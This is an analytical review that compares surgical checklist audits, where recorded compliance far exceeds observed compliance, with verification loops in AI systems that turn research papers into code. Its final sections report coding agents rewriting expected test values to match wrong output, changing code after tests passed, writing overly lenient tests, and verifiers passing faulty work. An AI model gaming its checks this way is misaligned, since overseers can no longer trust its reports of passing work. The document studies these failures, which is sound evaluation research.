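The 47 per cent figure is strict because Møller and colleagues counted an item only if someone said it aloud at the right time. Staff had checked the anaesthesia machine and the pulse oximeter without announcing it. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but often too early to qualify. Crediting those three checks in all 45 operations would raise observed compliance by about nine percentage points, and the gap would still exceed 30 points.

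The ticks were also a poor guide to what anyone had said. The published totals and rates of agreement imply that nurses ticked the antibiotic item in three of the five operations in which someone mentioned antibiotics, and in 28 of the 40 in which nobody did. The first group is too small for the difference to mean much, but there is no sign that the tick depended on the conversation. The patients may still have received the drug.

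Nurses seem to have ticked the sign-in items in blocks. In 31 operations they always ticked twelve of the fifteen items, including those on antibiotics, blood loss and X-rays or other images. In the other 14 they ticked none of those three. Yet staff mentioned the risk of blood loss in only two operations and the images in only one, so nurses can't have been ticking each item as it was answered.

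*Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!* (Brown, Bermingham and colleagues, 2021) reports the widest gap between recorded and observed compliance. At a single hospital in Adelaide, an audit of patients' notes put compliance at 100 per cent, while direct observation put it at 3.5 per cent. The observed figure is so low that it probably reflects a demanding standard as well as poor practice.

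*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) has the most observations, 854 from ten hospitals. The observers were operating-room staff who were not involved in the procedure and did not tell the team that they were observing. Teams went over the items due before anaesthesia in fewer than half of all operations, and at three hospitals in 5 per cent or less. However, the recorded side of this comparison is weak because it is a survey in which over 90 per cent of responding hospitals said they had introduced the checklist, which can be true even if their teams skip half the items.

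Staff also sometimes leave boxes unticked for work they have done. In *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (2018), Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues sent pairs of observers to 136 operations at a university hospital in Graz, Austria. Of the 79 errors the observers noted, ten were of this kind, and only five were clear cases of a tick made too early or without an answer from the team. An earlier audit at the same hospital had found just 57.2 per cent of checklists complete, so nurses there could evidently leave a box empty without much trouble, which may be why they made both kinds of error. But the observers announced their visits to department heads a week ahead and gave the teams feedback on the spot, and both would tend to discourage the more blatant false ticks.

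This Hawthorne effect affects the whole literature, but it mostly makes the gap look smaller than it is. At Mbile, staff used the checklist in a few operations at the start of the observations and in all of them in the last two days, but they filled in the forms no more completely than before. The covert observers in Colorado largely avoided the problem, as did the "secret shoppers" in *Methodology and bias in assessing compliance with a surgical safety checklist* (Poon, Zuckerman and Mainthia, 2013), which also found low compliance with parts of the time-out. In Copenhagen the recording system had been running for nearly a year before the study, long enough for many staff to stop thinking about it.

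Differing definitions of compliance are harder to deal with. *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland* (Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach, 2022) covers 8,622 operations at twelve hospitals and counts a section of the checklist as applied if staff completed at least one item in it. Average compliance across the three sections was 91 per cent by that standard, and 81 per cent when only sections that hospitals classed as fully applied were counted. The hospitals supplied the data without outside verification, so even the lower figure measures what was recorded, which may differ from what staff did.

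A stricter definition of compliance does not help much if the number still comes from a form. RMH, an Ontario hospital, counts an operation as compliant only when the team has dealt with every necessary item in all three pauses. It reported at least 99.8 per cent compliance in every half-year from 2016 to mid-2019. Another Ontario hospital reported a completed checklist in all 7,548 of its operations in 2016, according to CMH's *Surgical Safety Checklist (SSCL) Archives* (2023). These figures may be accurate, but that would be remarkable given what observers have seen elsewhere.

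Sometimes a hospital's reported checklist use doesn't match its own forms. A university hospital in Gondar, Ethiopia, reported using the checklist in every operation. In *Compliance with Surgical Safety Checklist completion in the operating room*, Melekie and Getahun (2015) reviewed the records of 282 operations there and found that staff had used it in 112, or 39.7 per cent. On those 112 forms, staff had ticked about 64 per cent of the items. These figures describe the paperwork and don't show whether staff did the checks they ticked.

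### The items and pauses that suffer most

Teams nearly always confirm the patient and the procedure before they cut, but they are much less reliable about the items meant to make people talk. The table gives figures from Copenhagen, where Møller and colleagues had both measures, and from Colorado, where Biffl and colleagues had only observations.

| Item | Copenhagen, recorded | Copenhagen, observed | Colorado, observed |
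|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and procedure, before incision | 100% | 100% | 95–99% |
| Site of the operation, before incision | 100% | 76% | 91% |
| Anaesthetist's concerns | 89% | 22% | 39% |
| Introductions | 96% | 7% | 30% |
| Risk or amount of blood loss | 69% | 4% | 19% |
| Essential images on display | 69% | 2% | 36% |

Observed compliance in Copenhagen ranges from 2 to 100 per cent in this table, but recorded compliance never falls below 69 per cent. Staff introduced themselves in three of 45 operations, and the nurses ticked the item in all three and in 40 of the other 42. A manager who had only the records would think that introductions were one of the hospital's strengths. A tick was 1.05 times as likely when the introductions had taken place as when they had not (the likelihood ratio), so it gave almost no information about whether they had.

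Some of these omissions are probably harmless. An anaesthetist at one of the British hospitals refused to say his name because everyone in the room already knew it, and Biffl and colleagues suggest that surgeons may see little point in discussing blood loss before a routine hernia repair. But if staff tick the skipped items anyway, the form looks the same when they skip them on a day when a stranger has joined the team or the operation is not routine.

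Of the three pauses, the sign-out usually has the lowest compliance. Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations in five British hospitals for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013). Teams attempted the time-out in 87.4 per cent of them and the sign-out in 8.8 per cent. Biffl and colleagues report that administrative audits had put use of the checklist at 95 per cent. The sign-out was also the weakest pause in Graz and had the lowest recorded compliance in Switzerland and Gondar.

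Copenhagen looks like an exception, because staff there covered 57 per cent of the sign-out items and 40 per cent of the sign-in items. But the sign-out figure excludes the nine operations with no sign-out, and counting those as zero lowers it to about 45 per cent.

The end of an operation is a bad time for the team discussion that the sign-out requires. At one of the British hospitals, an anaesthetist remembered the sign-out only as staff were moving the patient off the table, after the surgeon had left. WHO's list includes the sponge count in the sign-out, but both British hospitals had been counting long before the checklist arrived, and Aveling and colleagues found their equipment counts extremely thorough. So when a team misses the sign-out, it has usually still done the count but has not discussed the recovery plan or faulty equipment.

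A different problem with the sign-in is that the people it is meant to bring together are elsewhere. Gynaecologists took part in only two of the 45 sign-ins in Copenhagen. In the Swedish hospital study *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room*, teams mostly did the sign-in after the time-out, when the patient was already under anaesthesia and it was too late for the questions about allergies and a difficult airway.

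### Four kinds of empty tick

A tick is empty when it is not based on the check it is supposed to record. Staff in these studies made empty ticks in advance, from memory, on someone else's word, or after someone read the item aloud but nobody looked to confirm it. Some of these ticks are worse evidence than others.

**Ticks made in advance** record only what the nurse expects to happen. Amelia's ticks were made this way, as was the label for the specimen that was still inside the patient. These ticks are right as often as the team does the step, so a time-out ticked in advance is probably accurate, while a debrief ticked in advance at C&C probably wasn't. They can't show that the team forgot a step in a particular operation.

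**Ticks made from memory** can be accurate if the nurse was paying attention and fills in the form soon afterwards. At Mbile, nurses sometimes ticked the items for the first two pauses after the operation had started, based on their impression of what had happened. In one of ten operations observed for *Visual mapping of operating theatre team dynamics and communication for reflexive feedback*, someone completed the form in silence. A tick like this may be true, but the form no longer works as a reminder, because a nurse who discovers a missed antibiotic after the incision is too late to have it given on time. Memory also fades, and after three weeks Emily and her colleagues were answering "yes" to everything.

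**Ticks made on someone else's word** are harder to judge because WHO designed the checklist to work partly this way. If the person who gave the antibiotic a few minutes ago confirms it, that is good evidence. The tick is worthless as evidence when the person vouching for the step doesn't know whether it was done, or when the nurse assumes the answer without asking. Both happened at C&C, where the error alerts went to nurses who had not been present and nobody wanted to question the surgeon. If the nurse always defers to the surgeon, the record contains only the surgeon's opinion of their own compliance.

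**Ticks made after a spoken answer that nobody checks** are the hardest to detect. The coordinator reads the question and someone answers, but nobody looks at the patient's wristband or the drug chart. Observers in Graz twice heard the coordinator ask a question and then answer it. In another operation there, someone mentioned a mismatch in the operation site and the time-out continued anyway. In Colorado, 9 per cent of observers reported that most of the team was not paying attention, and 4 per cent that the team was "just going through the motions".

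Even observational studies normally count an item as done once someone has said it aloud. Møller and colleagues did this, so they left out silent checks of the pulse oximeter but counted any spoken confirmation, even if nobody had verified it. Observed compliance can therefore be too low for equipment and too high for questions such as the patient's identity, where it is easy to say yes without looking. To find unverified confirmations, a researcher has to compare the answer with what it describes, as Andersson and colleagues did with antibiotic infusions in Sweden.

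## How a paper-to-code loop decides that a criterion is met

RePro's verifier marks every criterion using a prompt that contains the code. It can't tick a criterion before the code exists, as nurses at C&C ticked the debrief before it happened, and it doesn't have to rely on someone else's word, as a nurse might rely on a surgeon's. But Zhou and colleagues designed the whole system around reading code, so the verifier never runs it.

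### From a paper to 165 criteria

Zhou and colleagues call the finished list of criteria a paper's fingerprint. The language model DeepSeek-V3 does most of the building, using the paper's text.

The model extracts units from the paper at three levels. It collects the main components of the data, model, training and evaluation at the framework level, and individual settings, such as a batch size, at the configuration level. Then it scans the paper paragraph by paragraph for anything it has missed. This produces an average of 238 units per paper over the 20 papers in PaperBench, of which 177 come from that scan. The system also finds the sentences that support each unit, so that a person or a model can look them up.

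Next, the model splits each unit into single facts and gives each fact a scope, which is the dataset, task or stage of training where it applies. For example, one sentence about robot hands becomes three criteria: one kind of network for the first group of tasks, a simpler kind for the others, and the same training algorithm for all. The scope matters because a paper may use one value early in training and another later, and code that swaps them is wrong even though it contains both. The model keeps equations whole. By this stage there are about 896 facts per paper.

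Many of these criteria repeat one another. RePro groups criteria with similar facts, deletes exact duplicates, and asks the model to keep the fewest criteria that cover each group, up to five per group. This leaves about 165 criteria.

The prompts favour requirements that can be checked by reading the code or a settings file. The extraction prompt tells the model to list claims that "must be true in the code", such as those about datasets, hyperparameters and loss functions. It covers the metric the paper used but not the score the paper achieved. The filtering prompt tells the model to prefer claims that a reviewer can confirm directly from those files. In its worked example, the model keeps a claim that the network has 12 layers and drops a claim that the design considers long-range dependencies.

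Leaving the claim about long-range dependencies off the list of criteria does no harm. But some precise requirements can be checked only by running the program, such as that each layer accepts the data it receives or that accuracy ends up near the published figure. Few of these can be included in the list, so code could meet every criterion and still crash on its first batch of data.

Coverage of what a reader can see also varies between papers. When a language model matched the criteria to the expert leaves, the criteria covered 98 per cent of the leaves for one paper but only 51 per cent for another.

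### What the verifier is told to do

A different model, OpenAI's o3-mini-high, writes the code. It drafts a skeleton of empty functions and then fills them in, using only the framework and configuration levels. DeepSeek-V3 then goes through the detailed criteria one at a time.

The verification prompt requires the model to describe what a correct implementation should contain, and then what the code does contain, before it gives its score of 0 or 1. The model must always give a score and should mention any doubts in its discussion, but the stopping rule uses only the score, so a pass counts the same whether or not the model expressed doubts.

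The prompt favors failing a criterion, since it instructs the model to be strict and to treat anything that appears to be missing as a failure. The software at C&C instead favored "yes" answers by highlighting the "yes" fields and sending alerts about the blanks.

Still, the instruction covers only one kind of doubt. If the model can't find a learning rate, it should return a fail. If it finds the right learning rate in a settings file but can't tell whether the training script loads that file, the prompt gives no default verdict. The prompt also bars the model from checking anything outside the criterion's scope, so a model that notices a likely crash elsewhere in the program has no reason to fail the learning-rate criterion. Although the prompt describes the model's input as "all the files and logs" from the attempt, no step in the pipeline runs the program, so there is no training log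 to read.

The planner and editor then act on the failures. Each round ends with an edit, so code that reaches the four-round limit has changed since the verifier last marked it.

### What four rounds of revision achieved

Zhou and colleagues measured the results on PaperBench Code-Dev. The weighted score is the benchmark's usual grade, and the last column gives the unweighted share of rubric leaves that passed.

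| Version of RePro | Weighted score | Leaves passed |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, no revision | 52.8% | 50.4% |
| One round | 55.8% | 53.9% |
| Two rounds | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| Three rounds | 60.2% | 59.7% |
| Four rounds (the default) | 62.6% | 61.0% |
| Five rounds | 61.4% | 60.8% |
| Default without the paragraph-by-paragraph criteria | 55.9% | 53.5% |
| Default without splitting units into single facts | 58.2% | 57.0% |

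Revision clearly improves the code, so the verifier must have been finding real faults. If it had passed everything, it would have prompted no edits. Most of the gain depends on the detailed, paragraph-by-paragraph criteria. Without them, the final code scores only about three points higher than the first draft.

Individual papers' scores moved a good deal in both directions, which the averages don't show. Over four rounds on 20 papers, the weighted score fell 18 times out of 80. In the fourth round, seven papers' scores fell, and two papers supplied nearly three-quarters of the average gain. One paper, which PaperBench labels all-in-one, finished five points below its first draft's score.

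The average score fell in the fifth round, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to diminishing returns and possibly to overfitting or accumulated noise. The largest drop in weighted score, from 62.3 to 47.5 per cent, was on a paper about neural networks that learn from physical equations. The number of leaves it passed fell by only one, out of 126, so an edit must have broken something that the experts considered important. Zhou and colleagues chose four rounds because that gave the best average on these same 20 papers, so the headline figure of 62.6 per cent is probably slightly too high.

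The RePro paper also credits its criteria with correcting difficult mathematics. On the GPT-2 study that supplied the learning-rate example, RePro passed 30 of 36 leaves, while PaperCoder, an earlier system that writes code in a single pass, passed 11. PaperCoder's errors included leaving out a matrix transpose and using a simple threshold where the study ranked its candidates and took the best. Careful reading can catch errors like these, but RePro's first draft had already passed 25 leaves, so the loop accounts for only five of the 19 leaves RePro gained over PaperCoder.

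### The 88 lost leaves

RePro's worst result against PaperCoder came on lca-on-the-line, a paper about how image classifiers cope with unfamiliar data. RePro passed 53 leaves that PaperCoder had failed but failed 88 that PaperCoder had passed. Zhou and colleagues largely blame the grader, which they say rejected correct code because it was written differently from the rubric's expected implementation. In their main example, the code used `model.feature_extractor()` where the grader required `model.fc`.

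Graders do make this sort of mistake, but the example isn't conclusive. In many standard image networks, `fc` is the final layer, which turns features into predictions. Whether the two expressions are equivalent depends on code that Zhou and colleagues don't show.

In Zhou and colleagues' other example, by contrast, the grader seems to have been right. The program loads all five unfamiliar datasets, but its validation script tests only one split of the data, and the grader failed every leaf that depended on the rest. A program that doesn't test all the datasets it loads hasn't reproduced the experiment. Zhou and colleagues report that mismatches of these kinds, repeated across six datasets, explain the vast majority of the 88 losses.

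A reader could find this fault too, because the choice of split was written into the script, yet it remained in the final code. Perhaps no criterion covered it, since the fingerprint matched only 65 per cent of this paper's leaves. Or the verifier may have failed it repeatedly without the editor fixing it. More worryingly, the verifier may have seen the code that loads the datasets and passed it. Zhou and colleagues don't report which happened. Four rounds of revision raised the share of leaves passed on this paper only from 19.6 to 21.1 per cent.

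### The pass rate that nobody reported

Comparing the verifier's marks with the grader's would show how often the verifier is wrong, but Zhou and colleagues publish only the grader's. They don't report the share of criteria that the loop had passed when it stopped, so the gap between that share and the grader's score is unknown.

They report that the criteria cover 79 per cent of the expert leaves on average. If every criterion had passed and every pass had been correct, the finished code should have met roughly 79 per cent of the leaves or more, but it met 61 per cent. On a paper that PaperBench labels lbcs, the criteria covered 97 per cent of the leaves and the code met only 50 per cent. False passes could explain these shortfalls, but so could criteria that were still failing when the rounds ran out, or mistakes by the grader.

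There is some evidence that criteria were often still failing when a loop ended. The fifth round changed the grade of 19 of the 20 papers, and a paper whose criteria had all passed would have had nothing left to edit. Unless the grader was inconsistent between readings, most loops ended because they ran out of rounds, so RePro's verifier was probably not passing everything. These figures don't show how many of its passes were false.

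The outside grader is also less independent than it looks. Like the verifier, it only reads the code, so both can miss a fault that appears only when the code runs. The grader is also o3-mini-high, the same model that wrote and edited the code. PaperBench recommends that model as a judge, but if it misunderstands a formula, it may write the wrong code and then grade it as correct. The verifier inside the loop at least came from a different company. Both models are now nearly two years old, and current ones would surely read code better, but they would still have to infer what a program does when nobody has run it.

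### A loop without criteria

Building a fingerprint costs about $3.95 per paper, roughly twice as much as the revision loop that uses it. *Enhancing Automated Paper Reproduction via Prompt-Free Collaborative Agents* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier that doesn't need one. It checks the output against the code-writing model's original instructions, such as to follow the paper's method strictly and leave no placeholders. It lists whatever is missing, and another model call revises the output. The system does this for each part of PaperCoder's plan and then for each code file. It gives no pass marks and runs no code, and because there is only one round, nothing checks the revision.

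With GPT-4.1 as the model, these steps raised PaperCoder's score on Code-Dev from 68.2 to 78.6 per cent. Lin and colleagues say that they matched RePro's relative gain (15 against 16 per cent) in one round instead of five. The comparison is loose, because GPT-4.1's unrevised code already scored higher than RePro's finished code, and the RePro figure comes from the fifth round, when its score had started to fall. The amount of work in a round also varies, since Lin and colleagues' method revises four planning documents as well as the code.

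One of Lin and colleagues' weaker results shows why a list of specific facts is useful. When they revised only the plan, the score on the GPT-2 study fell by 27 per cent. They attribute this to their verifier, which had prioritised overall completeness over details such as hyperparameters. Those details make up much of a RePro fingerprint.

### Systems that run the code

*AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2026) divides the checking between two agents. A research agent compares the code with a summary of the paper, much as RePro's verifier compares it with a criterion. A code agent runs the code, using a small sample of the data and stopping the training loop early to save time. It then fixes any errors, with up to 20 attempts at each stage. Finished code is therefore supposed to have passed both the research agent's review and a short run.

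RePro beat AutoReproduce by 13 points on Code-Dev, which Zhou and colleagues present as their margin over the best earlier system. But Zhao and colleagues had switched off AutoReproduce's debugging for that test, because the benchmark doesn't run any code. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether checking code by reading it works better than checking it by running it.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of running code on their own benchmark of 13 papers for which they had working reference programs. A language model first judged the generated code against the key points of each paper. With o3-mini writing the code, PaperCoder scored 90.4 out of 100 and AutoReproduce 90.9. But PaperCoder's code ran in only 18 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for AutoReproduce. Most of the errors were mismatches in the shape of the data inside the model, which are hard to avoid without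 test data.

The judge was more discerning when it also had the reference program. PaperCoder's score fell to 60.3 and AutoReproduce's to 75.2. The scores also agreed much better with those of human evaluators, and the correlation for AutoReproduce rose from 0.48 to 0.81. RePro's verifier works from the paper alone, without a reference program.

Even the better-informed judge's score barely fell when the programs' results got much worse. When Zhao and colleagues removed debugging and refinement from AutoReproduce, using a different model, the score fell only from 70.0 to 68.3. The average gap between the program's results and the reference results grew from 32 to 89 per cent, counting a program that doesn't run as a gap of 100 per cent. Removing refinement alone widened the gap to only 36 per cent, so nearly all of the increase came from removing debugging.

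A short run can miss mistakes such as a learning rate of 1e-5 instead of 1e-6, which the research agent has to catch by reading because the code still runs. *DeepCode* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) relies even more on running the code. Its system looks for missing or empty files and poor code quality, then runs the program on generated test data and patches it until the program runs without errors or the system reaches a limit. The plan for each paper includes target metrics, but the stopping rule doesn't use them, so a pass shows only that the program ran, not that its results were correct.

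Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) say in *ReproAgent* that agents often produce programs that run but leave out or change what the paper describes. In their system, a reviewer reads the code for each requirement and returns a pass or one of three kinds of failure, such as "missing". Separately, the system installs the program and runs short commands, plus benchmark commands if there are any. A failure in either check triggers a repair, but an individual requirement can pass without the code being run.

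The list of requirements matters here too. Without it, the average Code-Dev score fell by 14 points with Gemini-3-Flash. For one paper about image masks, the program still had a runnable structure but lacked the comparisons the paper named.

RePro's verifier marks the whole list again in each round. In ReproAgent, a repair order names the requirements that have already passed and protects them, and parts of the code whose requirements haven't changed aren't validated again. This should prevent some of the backsliding seen in RePro, but it also makes a false pass less likely to be rechecked.

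Running code seems to do little on its own to make it faithful to the paper. For *SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the same team graded generated code for 30 papers against 1,491 claims. On a scale from 0 to 1, OpenHands, a general coding system that runs programs and reacts to the results, beat a basic agent by at most 0.014 with three of the four models tested and by 0.093 with the fourth. The judge only read the code, so working code earned no direct credit.

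*PaperCompiler* (2026) describes a system that assigns the paper's requirements to particular files before writing those files. This makes a requirement harder to overlook, but it can't show that the finished code works.

An outsider often can't tell whether anyone confirmed a result by running the code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, found that 83 per cent of them release code but only 38 per cent release random seeds and execution traces. Without those records, it is hard to confirm that a run produced the reported number.

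The workflow in Hans and Bilionis (2026), *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, turns each computational result in a paper into a target, such as an error below 5 per cent. An agent can mark the target as matched only after recording a successful run, the code and settings behind it, and a comparison with the published result. The agent must write down the rule for judging that comparison before it judges the output. Scripts then check that the records exist and are consistent, and that the agent hasn't simply copied a figure from the paper.

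In twelve runs on four papers, the agents matched all 158 of their targets. This is partly because Hans and Bilionis queued as many as ten follow-up prompts telling each agent to continue until everything matched. The agents also chose the targets and the acceptance rules, and agents working on the same paper chose differently. A pass requires a run, but the agent has considerable influence over how closely that run must match the paper.

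## When the verifier looks and still passes faulty work

A verifier can read the code it marks and still miss a fault. The number of false passes left when a loop stops depends partly on how often the verifier misses faults, but much more on whether it misses the same ones every time it checks the code.

### Eight faults or almost none

Suppose, for illustration, that a paper yields 164 criteria and the first draft of the code leaves 40 of them unmet. The verifier flags 80 per cent of the unmet criteria and never flags one that the code meets. The editor repairs every fault the verifier flags and breaks nothing else.

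If the verifier misses the same faults each time, it catches 32 of the 40 in the first round and the editor repairs them. In the second round the verifier passes all 164 criteria, so the loop stops and reports 164 out of 164, although eight criteria are still unmet. In general, with u unmet criteria and a catch rate of s, u(1 − s) faults survive. More rounds don't reduce that number, because the verifier finds nothing new in them.

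If each round's misses are independent, the verifier still has an 80 per cent chance of catching a fault it missed before. The expected number of surviving faults after k full rounds is then u(1 − s)ᵏ, which is 8 after one round, 1.6 after two, 0.32 after three and about 0.06 after four.

The last figure assumes that the loop runs all four rounds, but it will stop sooner if the verifier misses every remaining fault. With these numbers, the loop has about an 8 per cent chance of stopping in the third round with at least one fault still in the code. This raises the expected number of surviving faults from 0.06 to 0.14, which is still tiny. If the verifier always misses the same faults, stopping early makes no difference, because more rounds would not have caught them.

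So two verifiers with the same catch rate can leave eight faults or almost none, and both loops will usually report that every check passed. Real verifiers fall between these extremes. A missing function is obvious on any reading, but a mismatch in the shape of the data may be invisible until someone runs the program. A catch rate of 80 per cent could therefore describe a verifier that always catches the same four faults in five and always misses the fifth.

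### How often a model misjudges one criterion

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models misjudge a single criterion. They gave 18 models one criterion at a time, with either a research report or the full log of a coding agent's work, and compared the models' verdicts with human labels in 2,458 cases. The coding logs average about 49,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Many of the criteria for these logs concern the agent's conduct, such as whether it read a file before editing it, so the task is similar to RePro's but not the same.

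The study scores each judge by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. The best scores were 94.7 per cent on research reports, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and 89.4 per cent on coding logs, by GPT-5.4. Measured against the final labels, the human annotators averaged 94.5 per cent on reports and 90.5 per cent on logs, so the best models were about as accurate as a trained person. This comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final labels came from their own verdicts. Newer models have since replaced these and would probably do better.

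Balanced accuracy combines the false-pass rate and the false-fail rate, which matter differently in a loop. GPT-5.4's score on coding logs means that the two rates add up to about 21 percentage points, but Peng and colleagues don't publish the split. They report that on coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was strict. A verifier's strictness on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its strictness on another.

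Even the strict judge produced false passes. One criterion required a coding agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs over a list of inputs. GPT-5.4 passed the criterion because the agent had done this for some tests, although other repetitive tests remained. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, failed a report that described the right software filter because the report never explicitly called it a necessary safeguard.

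If GPT-5.4 made errors at the same rate on met and unmet criteria, a first round with 40 unmet criteria out of 164 would produce about 4 false passes and 13 false fails. The false fails would lead the editor to change code that was already right, which is one way a revision could lower a score.

RePro's prompt tells the verifier to be strict, but this instruction is not a reliable fix. Peng and colleagues tested a strict prompt with six models on a fifth of their cases. On coding logs, it raised the balanced accuracy of the two weakest models by 8.5 and 11.8 points but lowered that of the strongest model, Kimi K2.6, by 9.2 points. Asking about five criteria at once lowered every model's balanced accuracy on coding logs by 19 to 35 points. RePro avoids that problem by checking one criterion at a time.

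The judge that graded RePro's finished code is older than any of these. When Starace and colleagues compared it with human graders in April 2025, it scored 0.83 overall on both precision and recall. About one in six of its passes was wrong, and it failed about one in six of the leaves that deserved a pass. The share of wrong passes depends partly on how much of the code was correct to begin with, so it isn't the share of faults that the judge misses. OpenAI's o1 did little better at the time, scoring 0.84, and cost $830 per paper, compared with $66 for the o3-mini judge.

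### Whether a second look helps

If a judge's errors were mostly random, asking it several times and taking the majority verdict would remove most of them. Peng and colleagues tried this with the same six models and found gains of no more than 4.5 points, most of which came within the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 3.6 points lower on coding logs with nine votes than with one.

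A breakdown of that model's verdicts explains the fall. On about 80 per cent of the criteria, it was right more often than wrong, and voting made it almost always right. On the other 20 per cent, a single verdict was right only 10.5 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine was never right. The zero follows from how the researchers defined this second group, but if every verdict had an independent 80 per cent chance of being right, only about 2 per cent of the criteria would have fallen into it. The model mostly repeated the same errors, so it was much closer to the verifier that leaves eight faults than to the one that leaves almost none.

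A loop has one advantage over a majority vote: a single fail is enough to send the editor back to the code. But if the verifier has a 10.5 per cent chance of catching a fault on each reading, the fault still has about a 64 per cent chance of going undetected after four readings.

Asking a different model should help more. Among GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, two models' errors overlapped by an average of only 20.6 per cent on coding logs and 16.1 per cent on research reports. That is still more than if their errors were independent. If overlap means the errors that two models share as a fraction of all the errors either makes, chance alone would produce about 7 per cent on the coding logs. Some criteria are evidently hard for all three models.

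### Repairs that satisfied the verifier

Zhuang, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *From Trajectories to Evidence*, describe a loop in which one model, GLM-5.2, does all the writing and checking. They work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, where AI agents adapt methods from research papers to the company's recommendation system. The model works in three contexts that don't share their reasoning. In one, it writes something, such as a proposal or code. In another, it compares the result with the evidence and lists objections. In the third, it lists what the next step will need, without having seen the work, and the system then looks for anything missing. The work moves on when there are no objections and nothing is missing.

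The loop's most impressive figure comes from the step from paper to proposal. Of 15 bundles of material for reproducing papers, 11 (73.3 per cent) passed at the first attempt, and all 15 passed with up to three rounds of repair. But a bundle passes when the loop's own verifiers accept it, so these figures measure the verifiers' approval and don't establish that the bundles were sound.

Zhuang and colleagues also audited the accepted bundles separately. All 479 passages cited as evidence could be traced to their sources, and all 107 core mechanisms had support in the papers. But the bundles covered only 458 of the 524 blocks of text in the papers' method sections, so about one block in eight was missing from work that had passed a check designed to find omissions. Some of the missing blocks may not have mattered to the next step. Zhuang and colleagues don't say whether people or a model carried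 out the audit.

At the step from proposal to code, the researchers compared code written with and without the loop. They define their three measures only loosely:

| Measure | Apparent meaning | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The code contains everything the next step needs | 92% | 97% |
| Observability | A run will record what someone needs to interpret it | 67% | 100% |
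| Alignment | The code does what the proposal describes | 50% | 52% |

Alignment, the closest of the three to a paper-to-code criterion, hardly changed. The loop made the code more complete and easier to inspect, but not much more faithful. A missing log entry is easy to notice, whereas code based on a misread instruction can look finished. If the model misread the proposal when writing the code, it may well misread it the same way when checking. Zhuang and colleagues warn that separate contexts may leave "correlated blind spots" when the same model does both jobs.

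The evidence for shared errors is indirect here, because the paper doesn't report how many misalignments the verifier flagged. The verifier may have flagged many of them, and the repairs may have failed. But the system is supposed to release code only when no objections remain, so misalignment in the released code presumably got past the verifier.

GLM-5.2 also did badly at the related task of judging whether a lesson from one experiment applied to another. It applied the lesson in four of 64 cases and was right in one. Its overall accuracy was 67.2 per cent only because nearly all the right answers were some form of "no". Rejecting the lesson every time would have scored 79.7 per cent. Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that a verifier can have respectable overall accuracy even when its passes are unreliable.

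### Tests that agree with the wrong answer

Running the code gives a verifier evidence it can't get by reading, but somebody still has to decide what to run and what result to expect. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) studied agents that wrote, ran and tested their own programs for finite element analysis, which calculates how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. The agents worked from detailed specifications instead of papers, which should have made checking easier.

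Six models attempted each of 17 tasks five times in each of two agent systems, making 1,020 attempts in all. They submitted 926 programs. The researchers compared the programs' output with that of reference programs and found that 249 of the submissions, or 27 per cent, were wrong.

The agent did some testing in all 249 cases. One of the systems, SimpleAgent, partly guarantees this because it blocks submission until the agent has run some code and the latest run has ended without an error. The other, OpenHands, has no such rule, but the agents had also run checks in all 103 of its failed submissions. Hamdi and colleagues sorted the weaknesses in these checks into six categories, and a submission can belong to more than one.

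| Weakness | Failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate coverage | 182 (73.1%) | The agent tested a solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Generic consistency checks | 175 (70.3%) | The agent took general properties, such as a symmetric matrix, as confirmation that the method was right |
| Tests that share the code's error | 71 (28.5%) | The agent misread a material property and used the misreading in both the code and the tests |
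| Tests changed to fit the code | 30 (12.0%) | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Code changed after testing | 15 (6.0%) | The agent altered a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version untested |
| Tests too lenient | 11 (4.4%) | The agent allowed an error larger than the expected answer, so an output of zero would have passed |

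In a task about metal that hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misread one of the material's parameters when it wrote the program. It then used the same misreading to work out the expected answers for its tests. The tests passed because the code and the expected answers were wrong in the same way, so rerunning them would not have revealed the error. The program failed four of the benchmark's five checks.

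At least one of the first two weaknesses appeared in 220 of the 249 failures, or 88 per cent. The researchers didn't classify the tests behind the 677 correct submissions, so this figure doesn't show that narrow or generic tests caused those failures. If the tests behind the correct submissions were narrow or generic just as often, the agents that succeeded may simply have written better code, and knowing that a test was narrow or generic wouldn't help to tell a wrong program from a right one.

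The percentages are also less exact than they look. Three language models classified the failures, using definitions the researchers developed partly by reading more than 20 cases. The three models gave identical sets of labels in only 104 cases, and a fourth model chose the labels for the rest. Agreement was highest on whether the agent had changed the code after testing, which is a matter of record, and lower on whether its tests were adequate.

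Fourteen of the 15 cases of code changed after testing came from SimpleAgent. It checks that the latest run ended without an error but not that the agent is submitting the code that ran. RePro has a similar gap when it reaches its round limit, because its last step is an edit that goes unchecked.

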